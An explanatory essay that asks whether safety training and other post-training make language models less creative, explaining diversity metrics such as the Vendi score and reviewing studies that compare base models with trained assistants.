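# Does safety training make language models less creative? The evidence, and what psychology says about constraints

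## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training that makes them answer questions, follow instructions and turn down harmful requests. For several years writers and researchers have complained that this training also makes the models less creative, and many blame the part of it that aims at safety.

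The complaint usually starts when someone gives the same story prompt many times to the raw model and to the assistant made from it, then compares how much each model's stories differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish the training data and the intermediate versions. The prompts were story premises that Reddit users had posted for one another. The researchers collected sixteen stories per prompt from each model and estimated how many distinct stories each batch contained, from 1 (all the same) to 16 (nothing in common). The raw model scored 6.9. Two assistants made from it, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly, scored about 2.6 each. But when another language model compared the stories in pairs, it picked the assistants' stories over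 the raw model's more than 97% of the time.

That judge thought the assistants wrote better stories, but the stories were much alike. Deciding whether this is a loss of creativity, and whether safety training has anything to do with it, requires a definition of creativity and an account of how developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers first pretrain a model by repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. The Olmo 3 model in the comparison above was pretrained on about six trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little or no training in answering users. If a user asks it for a story, it may write one, but it may also repeat itself or drift into another kind of document. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025)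 got around this problem by giving the model the first twenty tokens of a human story to continue. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) excluded the base model because its stories were incoherent.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published recipe that many later studies reuse, defines it as a collection of techniques that includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training usually proceeds in three stages.

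In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs a large set of requests with good responses and trains the model to imitate those responses by predicting them. The Olmo 3 assistant that answers directly was trained on about 2.2 million such examples, many of them written by other language models.

The next stage, preference training, uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result in fewer steps. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model.

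The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program uses a fixed rule to check the model's answer and rewards the model accordingly. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-language assistant trained this way on mathematics, code, Arabic grammar, placing Arabic vowel marks, and following instructions.

### Where safety training sits

Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful output. Developers mix it into the other post-training stages instead of giving it a separate one. The SFT stage of *Jais 3*, for example, teaches the chat format and the safety behaviours together. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the finished model, since any of these steps can change them.

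Much of the data used in safety training consists of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, so that the model learns when not to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes adding short, harmless requests of the "Write..." or "Explain..." type, with sensitive wording kept where it sounded natural. Without them, nearly every short request in its safety data would have been paired with a refusal. Safety training can also use pairs of answers in which the harmless or less biased answer is marked as the better one.

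Safety examples are a modest share of the post-training data. The SFT data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, contain 939,344 examples, of which about 111,000, or 12%, come from three safety collections. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, lists about 110,000 safety examples among 2.1 million at the SFT stage, roughly 5%, and about 27,000 among 150,000 preference pairs, or 18%. These shares don't measure influence, since a small set of examples can change a model a good deal.

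Researchers seldom isolate this material. Most write about "alignment", by which they usually mean post-training as a whole. In a typical study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four "aligned" versions, one of which had gone through SFT alone and another through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They describe alignment as aiming to make models behave safely, follow instructions and perform better on complex tasks. *Tulu 3* likewise lists safety as one core skill alongside reasoning, mathematics, coding, precise instruction following and knowledge recall. A result about "aligned models" therefore reflects the combined effect of post-training and shouldn't be read as a result about safety training alone.

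Even specialists have attributed a model's uniform answers to the wrong training method. A post on the forum LessWrong, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", discussed the oddly uniform answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (mode collapse is the bunching of a model's outputs around a few kinds). *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* then reported that OpenAI had trained that model on the same human feedback data but with a method other than RLHF. The words "due to RLHF" were removed from the original post's title.

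### Creativity, novelty and diversity

Psychologists usually call something creative when it is both novel and useful. Novelty is how much it differs from what already exists or from what people expect. Usefulness means fitness for a purpose; for example, a proof has to hold, and an ending has to suit its story. A string of random words is novel but not useful, while a competent retelling of Cinderella may serve its purpose well and contain nothing new.

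Output diversity is the degree to which a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Only a set of answers can be diverse, as Peeperkorn and colleagues point out, but a single story can be novel. A hundred stories that each copy a different famous plot are diverse without being novel. A model that wrote the same startling story every time would score at the bottom of any diversity scale, even though the story would startle someone reading it for the first time.

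Something close to this second case does occur. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current assistants and found a character called Elias in 26.5% of them. The name occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels and 2,428 times per million in the assistants' stories. A reader of recent fiction would have no reason to find the name stale in one of these stories, but would after reading twenty of them.

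There are good reasons to consider diversity when discussing creativity. Peeperkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of about sixty years of academic writing on creativity that identified variety as a component of creativity, and they add that a writer looking for ideas needs several different ones to choose from. Many critics go further and treat diversity and creativity as the same thing. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the damage as a severe loss of "'diversity' or 'creativity'", and Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, the best-known statement of the claim, defines creativity as syntactic and semantic diversity. Under that definition, any loss of diversity is a loss of creativity, and no experiment could show otherwise. D K and Hatzel are more careful and measure only how similar stories are to one another, which they call a "distinct but related question".

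### Three kinds of restriction

"Restriction" also covers several different things, and it matters which of them a critic has in mind.

A topical restriction limits the subjects, acts or characters that a model will write about. Safety training imposes this kind of restriction on purpose. If a crime novelist asks for a scene in which a poisoner prepares the dose and the assistant declines, the novelist knows at once that there is a limit and roughly where it is.

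A stylistic restriction limits tone, wording, form or layout. *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that would not write poetry without rhyme, but a fixed tone is a more common complaint. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human stories off partway and had successive versions of an Olmo model, from the base model to the end of post-training, finish them. Later versions wrote more emotionally neutral endings with less conflict and surprise, and the endings grew more alike in style, whether the opening came from *The New Yorker* or a free self-publishing site.

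In a distributional restriction, training has moved probability towards a few typical outputs and away from the rest, all of which remain permitted. The name Elias is the obvious example, along with the lighthouse that appears in 51.2% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories. An assistant is free to write about a woman called Ruth who runs a laundromat, but it is unlikely to.

*Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* (2024), a community post, measured the probabilities directly. It gave models the opening of a fantasy chapter that stopped just before the main character's name. In most base models, the most likely continuation had a probability of 4% or less, while the assistants' probabilities were far more concentrated on a few names. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was an exception at 28%, which made the author doubt that it was a true base model.

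An explicit ban also does not undo a distributional restriction. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a first name 7.3% of the time, on average across the models they tested. When they gave the models a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead.

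These categories can overlap. Presumably no one at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, wrote a rule against surprise in fiction, so the flat tone that Li and colleagues measured limits style but came from a shift in probabilities. The distinction still matters because a writer can argue with or work around a rule far more easily than an unstated tendency.

### The charge and the usual reply

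With these terms in hand, the charge against safety training comes to four premises:

1. Post-training makes a model's outputs less varied.
2. The safety part of post-training is what does this.
3. Less varied output is less creative output.
4. The model has lost the ability to write otherwise, and has not merely changed what it writes by default.

Few critics state the whole argument, and not all of them need to. The first three premises are enough to support the claim that safety training makes a model's ordinary output less creative. The fourth extends the claim to what the model can do. Any one of the four could be false while the others are true, and it matters a good deal which one is false.

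If the narrowing comes from imitating a limited set of example answers, or from judges who prefer familiar prose, then a developer could remove every refusal from the training data and still get the same narrow output, such as the recurring name Elias. Relaxing the safety rules would then add risk without adding variety. If variety and creativity are separate qualities, the verdict also depends on what the user wants. The narrowing matters little to someone who wants one good story, but a lot to someone who wants fifty different premises.

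Two more terms are needed to discuss ability. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one kind of response when the prompt does not ask for another. Steerability is the model's ability to produce another kind when told to. A model with severe default collapse could still be perfectly steerable, and a better prompt would then fix the problem. If the model has also lost steerability, prompting will not help much and the developer has to change the training.

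Those who are less worried often reply that constraints make people more creative. A poet who needs a rhyme may find a word she would never otherwise have looked for, and psychologists have found in experiments that limits can help people under some conditions. So the restrictions on a language model may do no harm, and may even improve its writing.

Someone who replies that constraints can help creativity can accept that post-training narrows a model's output, and even that safety training is responsible, but still dispute that the model is therefore less creative. This argument relies on an analogy, so it needs both a sound finding about people and a real similarity between their constraints and the model's. The standard examples, such as the sonnet, are stylistic constraints that the poet knows about and has usually chosen. A refusal to write a scene looks more like a taboo or censorship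 than like a metre. A shift in the model's output probabilities also gives the writer no rule to work against, so anyone who extends the argument to that case has to explain how an unstated limit could prompt the search for a better word.

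## How creativity loss is measured in language models

Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by the reasoning assistant made from it. Diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure that counts different words and phrases, but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on one that estimates how far apart the stories are in meaning. Both results are correct, yet they could be used to support opposite conclusions about post-training, so it is hard to weigh the evidence on the four premises without knowing what each measure responds to.

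### Which outputs to compare

Researchers measure diversity both within a prompt and across prompts. To measure it within a prompt, they give a model the same request many times and compare the answers, as Karouzos and colleagues did with sixteen stories per premise. To measure it across prompts, they compare single answers to many different requests. Guo, Shang and Clavel did this with 10,000 inputs per task in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* to describe a model's language in general. The two measures can give opposite results. For example, a model that wrote a different story for each premise, but repeated that story whenever it got the same premise, would show no diversity within a prompt and plenty across prompts.

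The third level is across models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared each model's answers with its own other answers and with those of other models. In one test, described by the technology news site The Decoder, 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time. Two ideas dominated the answers: time as a river and time as a weaver. Switching to another company's model would probably not have produced a fresh metaphor.

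*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises experiments by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did. It is fairer to compare many people with many models than with many samples from one model, because a hundred writers draw on a hundred different lives, and a single novelist who answered the same premise a hundred times would repeat herself too.

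### Probabilities and wording

Token entropy is the most direct measure, since it uses the model's probabilities rather than its finished text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one dominates. If four names are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one name has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Researchers can average entropy over all the tokens in a text.

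Average token entropy mixes trivial choices with important ones. A model might split its probability between "said" and "replied" in every line of dialogue but write the same plot about a lighthouse keeper every time, and its entropy would still look healthy. Conversely, uncertainty over a single token near the start, such as "desert" or "harbour", could lead to very different stories but barely change the average.

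Other measures count the wording of the finished text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the simplest count divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Longer texts do worse on this ratio because common words keep coming back. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the same number of n-grams, 40,000, for every model. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected count called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

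EADₙ = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

Here U is the number of different n-grams in the outputs, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. With a toy vocabulary of 100 tokens and a text 100 tokens long, that number is about 63, so a text with 50 different tokens scores 0.79. If the text is 200 tokens long, the expected number is about 87, and 50 different tokens score 0.58. Karouzos and colleagues average the result over n-grams of one to five tokens.

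EAD corrects for length but measures only wording, so a hundred paraphrases of Cinderella would score high. Guo and colleagues point out that even an untrained model could show high lexical diversity by emitting random tokens. A base model stuck in a loop would score low however unusual its ideas were, which may partly explain why the Olmo 3 base model scored only 0.23.

### Distance in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use a second neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The usual measure, often labelled SBERT after the Sentence-BERT family of networks, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

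This average is easy to understand, but it levels off even as diversity keeps growing. Suppose that sixteen stories divide evenly among several unrelated plots, and that stories with the same plot are identical. The score is 0.53 with two plots, 0.80 with four, 0.93 with eight, and 1.00 with sixteen. Doubling the number of plots from two to four raises the score by 0.27, but doubling it from eight to sixteen raises it by only 0.07. Friedman and Dieng (2022) criticise average dissimilarity for this reason in *The Vendi Score*.

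In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds of thing a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). They then built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which only one of these changed at a time and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly.

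Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three components, and its performance changed with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using it and recommend Graph Entropy, which starts by linking the texts into a network, followed by the Vendi score. None of the 21 measures responded to only one component. The test used single sentences, so the ranking may not hold for whole stories. The advice still matters because average distance is so common in this field.

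Another measure is based on whether outputs imply or contradict one another. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both orders. They then average over all pairs and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means that the outputs imply one another, near 1 that they are logically unconnected, and above 1 that they tend to conflict.

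This works best for questions of fact or opinion, where two answers can use nearly the same words and take opposite sides. It works less well for fiction. Two stories can be identical except that one ends with "The keeper drowned" and the other with "The keeper survived", and those endings contradict each other. A story about a lighthouse and a story about a laundromat don't, so the pair that differs more can get the lower diversity score. The classifier was also built for single sentences, so the researchers have to pair the stories' sentences by position. Even on contested political questions, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether a high score reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

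### The Vendi score by hand

The Vendi score gives the effective number of different outputs in a batch. Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and a forest in which nearly every tree is a pine has a number close to one. For n outputs, the calculation starts with an n-by-n table K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. After dividing every entry by n, one finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix and takes the exponential of their entropy:

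VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Eigenvalues describe how much of a matrix lies along each of its independent directions, and here they always add up to 1. If a batch consists of groups of identical texts, and the groups have nothing in common, each group has one eigenvalue equal to its share of the batch, and the rest are 0.

Take four stories that form two identical pairs. K divided by 4 looks like this:

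```
1/4  1/4   0    0
1/4  1/4   0    0
 0    0   1/4  1/4
 0    0   1/4  1/4
```

Each pair makes up half the batch, so the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693, and the exponential of that is 2.0, which means the batch has as much variety as two distinct stories.

If three of the stories are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0. The entropy is 0.216 + 0.347, about 0.562, and the score is about 1.75. Both batches contain two different stories, but the Vendi score is lower for this one because three of its four stories are the same.

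A batch of two stories with a similarity of 0.5 also scores 1.75, because its eigenvalues are again 3/4 and 1/4. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether one story dominates or all the stories partly overlap. It also can't exceed the number of outputs, so a score from a batch of sixteen isn't directly comparable with one from a batch of a hundred. The score depends entirely on the similarities in the table, which Karouzos and colleagues calculate from embeddings, so their Vendi scores don't reflect differences that the embeddings fail to capture. Friedman and Dieng say that the score needs a measure of quality alongside it, since four unrelated strings of nonsense would score the maximum of 4.

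### What embeddings miss

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with eight annotators' judgments of 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with how alike the annotators found the texts in meaning (1 would be perfect agreement) and only 0.140 with how alike they found them in form. A method that matches texts sentence by sentence did better on meaning, with a correlation of 0.606.

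The researchers then applied 25 measures, covering five dimensions of language, to 18 models. The models' answers were similar in overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, structure and conventions such as how they open and close. Using only embeddings would have captured the similarity but missed most of the differences. Hu and colleagues also found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more alike, while different models became less alike in many respects. This trend is less certain because the models' size and architecture changed over the same years.

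*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) found that when several models exchanged text for 200 to 1,000 rounds, the meaning of what they wrote converged, although the wording still varied. By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) found that when models polished text written by people, the core content survived, but variation in the complexity of the writing shrank by 21 to 50%. The results may differ because of who supplied the ideas. A person who asks for a rewrite has already fixed the content, so the model can only make the style more uniform.

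The apparent trend can even reverse when a study measures a different kind of diversity. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Augenstein (2025) counted the distinct claims about the world in 1.7 million answers from 27 models. The diversity of claims had risen substantially over three years, though every model still offered less than a web search did. This finding doesn't contradict the complaints about fiction, because a model can make more distinct claims than its predecessor and still tell the same story every time.

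### Counting only acceptable answers

Unlike the measures described so far, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the outputs are good, and it does so in two steps. It uses prompts that allow many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or for an African capital. In *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), which applies the benchmark, the model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier then groups answers that are functionally the same, meaning roughly that a user who has seen one would gain nothing from another. The number of groups is the diversity score. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the classifier learned this distinction from 1,000 pairs that the benchmark's makers labelled by hand.

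The second step adds quality. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explains that an answer gets its quality score only if it belongs to a new group, and that each answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before because users lose patience. If every answer has a quality of 1 and the first counts in full, ten copies of one answer score 1 in total, while ten different answers score about 4.5. A new idea that first appears on the tenth attempt adds 0.13.

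This measure is closer to what a user wants than an average distance, but it relies on two automatic judgements. The first is the classifier's judgement of whether two answers are distinct, which is difficult when, for example, two riddles have different settings but the same trick. The second is the quality score, which will be too low for the unusual answers the benchmark is meant to find if the judgements behind it favour familiar prose. Some of the prompts also require no creativity. A model can get a perfect diversity score by naming ten African capitals, which only takes knowledge of geography.

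Researchers can also account for quality by discarding unacceptable outputs and measuring the diversity of the rest, which is called quality-filtered diversity. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculate the average embedding distance once for all sixteen outputs and once for only the correct ones. If diversity falls across all outputs but not among the correct ones, the fall is mostly due to the model making less varied mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the fall in diversity remained after filtering, compared with 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

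Fiction has no correct answers, so a person or another model has to decide which stories pass, and the result depends on how strict that judge is. A lenient judge accepts incoherent stories that look diverse, while a strict one may reject the strangest stories along with the worst. A base model could lose much of its apparent advantage whether the rejected stories are incoherent or just strange, and someone would have to read them to find out which they are.

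### Ratings and psychological tests

Ratings of whole texts come closer to the ordinary idea of creativity, because a reader can consider both whether a story is new and whether it works. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes several rating schemes. In the creative writing section of Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt and choose between two models' answers. EQ-Bench uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge stories on nine criteria.

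These ratings rise with general ability. Across the models that Schapiro and colleagues examined, creative writing scores correlated with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at 0.87 for Chatbot Arena and 0.77 for EQ-Bench. Some connection is reasonable, since a model that loses track of its plot will write worse stories. But with correlations this high, a good rating may reflect competence more than originality. A rater who reads only one story also can't tell whether the model keeps producing the same one.

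Psychological tests such as the Divergent Association Task (DAT) are designed to produce a score without raters. In the DAT, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is 100 times the average cosine distance between pairs of words, usually for the first seven valid words. The SBERT measure of diversity uses the same arithmetic, but between answers instead of within one answer.

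The DAT is a rather indirect measure of creativity even in people. Schapiro and colleagues report that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Test, in which people think up uses for a common object. Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievements.

A more serious problem for models is that something with no creativity can score highly. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and found that no family of models outscored these random nouns at any temperature tested (the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that keeps adding whichever word is farthest from those already chosen. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

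The DAT measures novelty but not fitness, so it leaves out half of the definition of creativity. Nakajima and colleagues propose a conditional version in which the words must differ from one another but also relate to a cue. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced words including "harmony", "coalition" and "fragmentation". Random nouns fail this version because they are unrelated to the cue.

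The Remote Associates Test measures whether a model can find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Schapiro and colleagues found that a model's score on this test predicted its creative writing scores only because both reflected general ability. Despite its faults, the DAT was the best predictor of creative writing among the tests they tried.

### Does less variety mean less creativity?

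Schapiro and colleagues found that none of the psychological tests significantly predicted how much a model's answers varied. If less varied output were less creative, as the third premise holds, measures of creativity and diversity should rise and fall together. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of all because the words within each of its lists were distant in meaning, but the lists were much the same, and 39 of the 40 included the word "quasar". The researchers conclude that connecting distant ideas in a single answer may be a separate ability from giving a different answer next time.

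In their benchmark data, models with more general ability tended to get higher ratings for creative writing, but their responses tended to vary less. On Jiang and colleagues' prompts, the correlation between MMLU-Pro scores and diversity was −0.59.

Human raters provide more direct evidence. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had chains of people or chains of AI agents plan, write, review and revise stories. Separate, non-expert judges rated each story for creativity, and the researchers measured diversity by the distance in meaning between stories from the same prompt. Stories from the all-AI chains were rated more creative than those from the all-human chains, but they were less diverse. Expert readers might have judged differently, but the result is evidence against treating less diversity as the same thing as less creativity.

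Variety without creativity is even easier to find. Random nouns are highly varied and beat every family of models on the DAT, but nobody would call picking words at random creative.

Mathematics offers a case where the value of an answer doesn't depend on a rater's taste. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. It states that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In 2026 Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, helped to find a counterexample in three variables, which disproves the conjecture for three or more dimensions. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains how to check it. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, which guarantees that the map can be reversed nearby. But the map sends three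 different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed everywhere.

Checking the map takes a few minutes of algebra, but finding it was much harder. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. The counterexample is therefore novel and useful, and it would disprove the conjecture even if Fable gave the same map every time.

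One mathematical discovery doesn't show that models are creative in general, or that they can write creative fiction. It does show that low diversity and high creativity can go together, so the third premise is false as a general rule. A weaker version still holds, because a search for something new often needs variety. A model that kept trying the same failed construction would never have found the map. Novelty also wears off with repetition, as it does with the name Elias, so a second copy of the counterexample added nothing after the first had changed mathematics.

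## Whether trained assistants write less varied text than base models

The first premise is about how base models differ from the assistants that developers make from them, but early research mostly compared assistants at different points in their training. Users had noticed that ChatGPT seemed to know only a few jokes. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, tried to measure this lack of variety. It found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token probabilities and on the variety of finished answers.

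The result that later papers cite most often is slightly older and comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. Each version wrote sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the measure based on implication and contradiction showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, the two models differed much less in variety.

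Kirk and colleagues found that adding RLHF after SFT reduced variety on one task, though people tend to remember this as proof that RLHF makes assistants repetitive in general. In some early tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference between the two models, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs. They didn't compare either model with the base model.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether a model could stand in for a population of people who think differently, which is harder than varying its words. In one task they asked for the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". They put each question twice to each of 150 simulated people, some of whom they created by giving the model an age, an occupation and a home town. Their score measures how much more the answers differ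 between two people than between one person's two attempts. If everyone in the population has the same associations, the two differences will be about equal.

Human participants scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, a reliable effect but a small one compared with the gap between models and humans. Models that had only been instruction-tuned were already far too uniform.

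The other task used answers to questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each thing. For people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training reduced the estimate for models by about 0.08, though the estimate sometimes rose for the Gemma models.

Murthy and colleagues planned to include one true base model, Llama 2, but it gave so many invalid answers that they left it out of the results. D K and Hatzel had the same problem with incoherent stories. Base models are hard to test because they often don't do what the prompt asks, but researchers who drop them for that reason can't test the first premise.

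### Tasks where predictable answers are wrong

West and Potts got round this by choosing tasks that are easy to complete and call for unpredictable answers. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four assistants made from it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 usable answers from each. The base model already produced 7 more often than any other number, but the assistants did so much more often. Their answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model's. Meta's own assistant answered 7 most of the time.

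This task is small, but it is an unusually clean test because every number from 0 to 10 is an equally good answer. A loss of variety after post-training therefore can't be explained as merely the removal of bad answers.

But when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four large assistants used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, largely because they avoided repeats. A random list of ten numbers from this range usually contains about three repeats, as the base model's lists did, but the assistants' lists most often had none. An assistant can apparently vary its choices within one answer, where its earlier choices are in the context, and still give nearly the same answer in each new conversation.

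Predictability is also a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their move probabilities and always played the best reply to the most likely move. The large base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 21 points for the assistant trained by SFT alone and 50 for Meta's assistant. In a version of hide and seek, where an ideal player would escape about 85% of the time, the base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Meta's assistant 31%.

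The last test used poems, which are closer to what critics have in mind. Human judges compared four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, five per model on each topic, and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, but it never wrote the most pleasant one, and it wrote the one preferred overall on only one topic. Its coffee poem that won on originality began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while an assistant's began "Rich aroma fills the air".

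Four contests are too few to establish much, and because each had a single winning poem, a model could win with one striking poem and four poor ones. The judges' preferences are more informative. They judged the base model's best work original, but typically ranked its poems tenth or eleventh out of fifteen in preference. Preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

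### Following one model through its training

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 at every stage of its post-training, using a wider range of tasks than Kirk, Murthy or West and their colleagues did. They tested 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks covering summarising, programming, mathematics, following instructions, writing stories, and answering questions on which people hold different values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from every version, with the same settings.

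The versions form three lines of training that all start from the same base model. The first, Think, produces the assistant that reasons before it answers. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked examples written by just two other language models. The second, Instruct, produces the assistant that answers directly, and its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The third, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

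The table below gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity as average distance in meaning and averaged it over all 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

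Both assistants keep little more than a third of the base model's variety. On the Vendi score, the average batch of sixteen answers falls from the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers to about 1.8. The loss is largest on questions of value and fact. The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on a set of contested political and moral questions.

Instruct ends up 38% below the base model, but its SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT and lost 62% of its variety. Further training on broader data brought some of that variety back. We can't tell from this study what the same data would have done to a fresh base model, but the comparison does rule out the idea that one method, whether SFT or DPO, always reduces variety.

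The 93% for RL-Zero also needs some care, because in many respects these models stayed close to the base model in quality as well as variety. On a set of school mathematics problems they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's but beat them in only about half of the comparisons, as one would expect if nothing in their training had rewarded good stories. RL-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning can leave variety nearly intact, but not that a developer can get better stories while keeping that variety.

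Stories started with the most variety, but the number of distinct stories per batch fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while ratings became much better. On the measure of implication, the assistants' stories still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, so they weren't copies. They described different events but were about much the same things.

The sampling settings probably narrowed the measured gap in variety between the base model and the trained ones. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the makers of Olmo 3 recommend 1.0 for the base model. A lower temperature makes any model's output more uniform, so at 1.0 the base model would presumably have written more varied stories, though also more incoherent ones.

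### Reasoning switched off

The Think assistant writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer, and this reasoning might make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty block of reasoning at the start of the model's response, so that it answered directly. If the reasoning were responsible, skipping it should have restored the variety.

Having the model answer without reasoning first mostly did not make its answers more varied. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on the school mathematics problems and by 32 on geometry, while the diversity of the answers barely changed. Stories did become slightly more varied. The average distance between them rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what the model had lost since the base stage. Reasoning may impose a mild template on stories, but most of the narrowing is in the trained model and affects its answers whether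 or not it reasons first.

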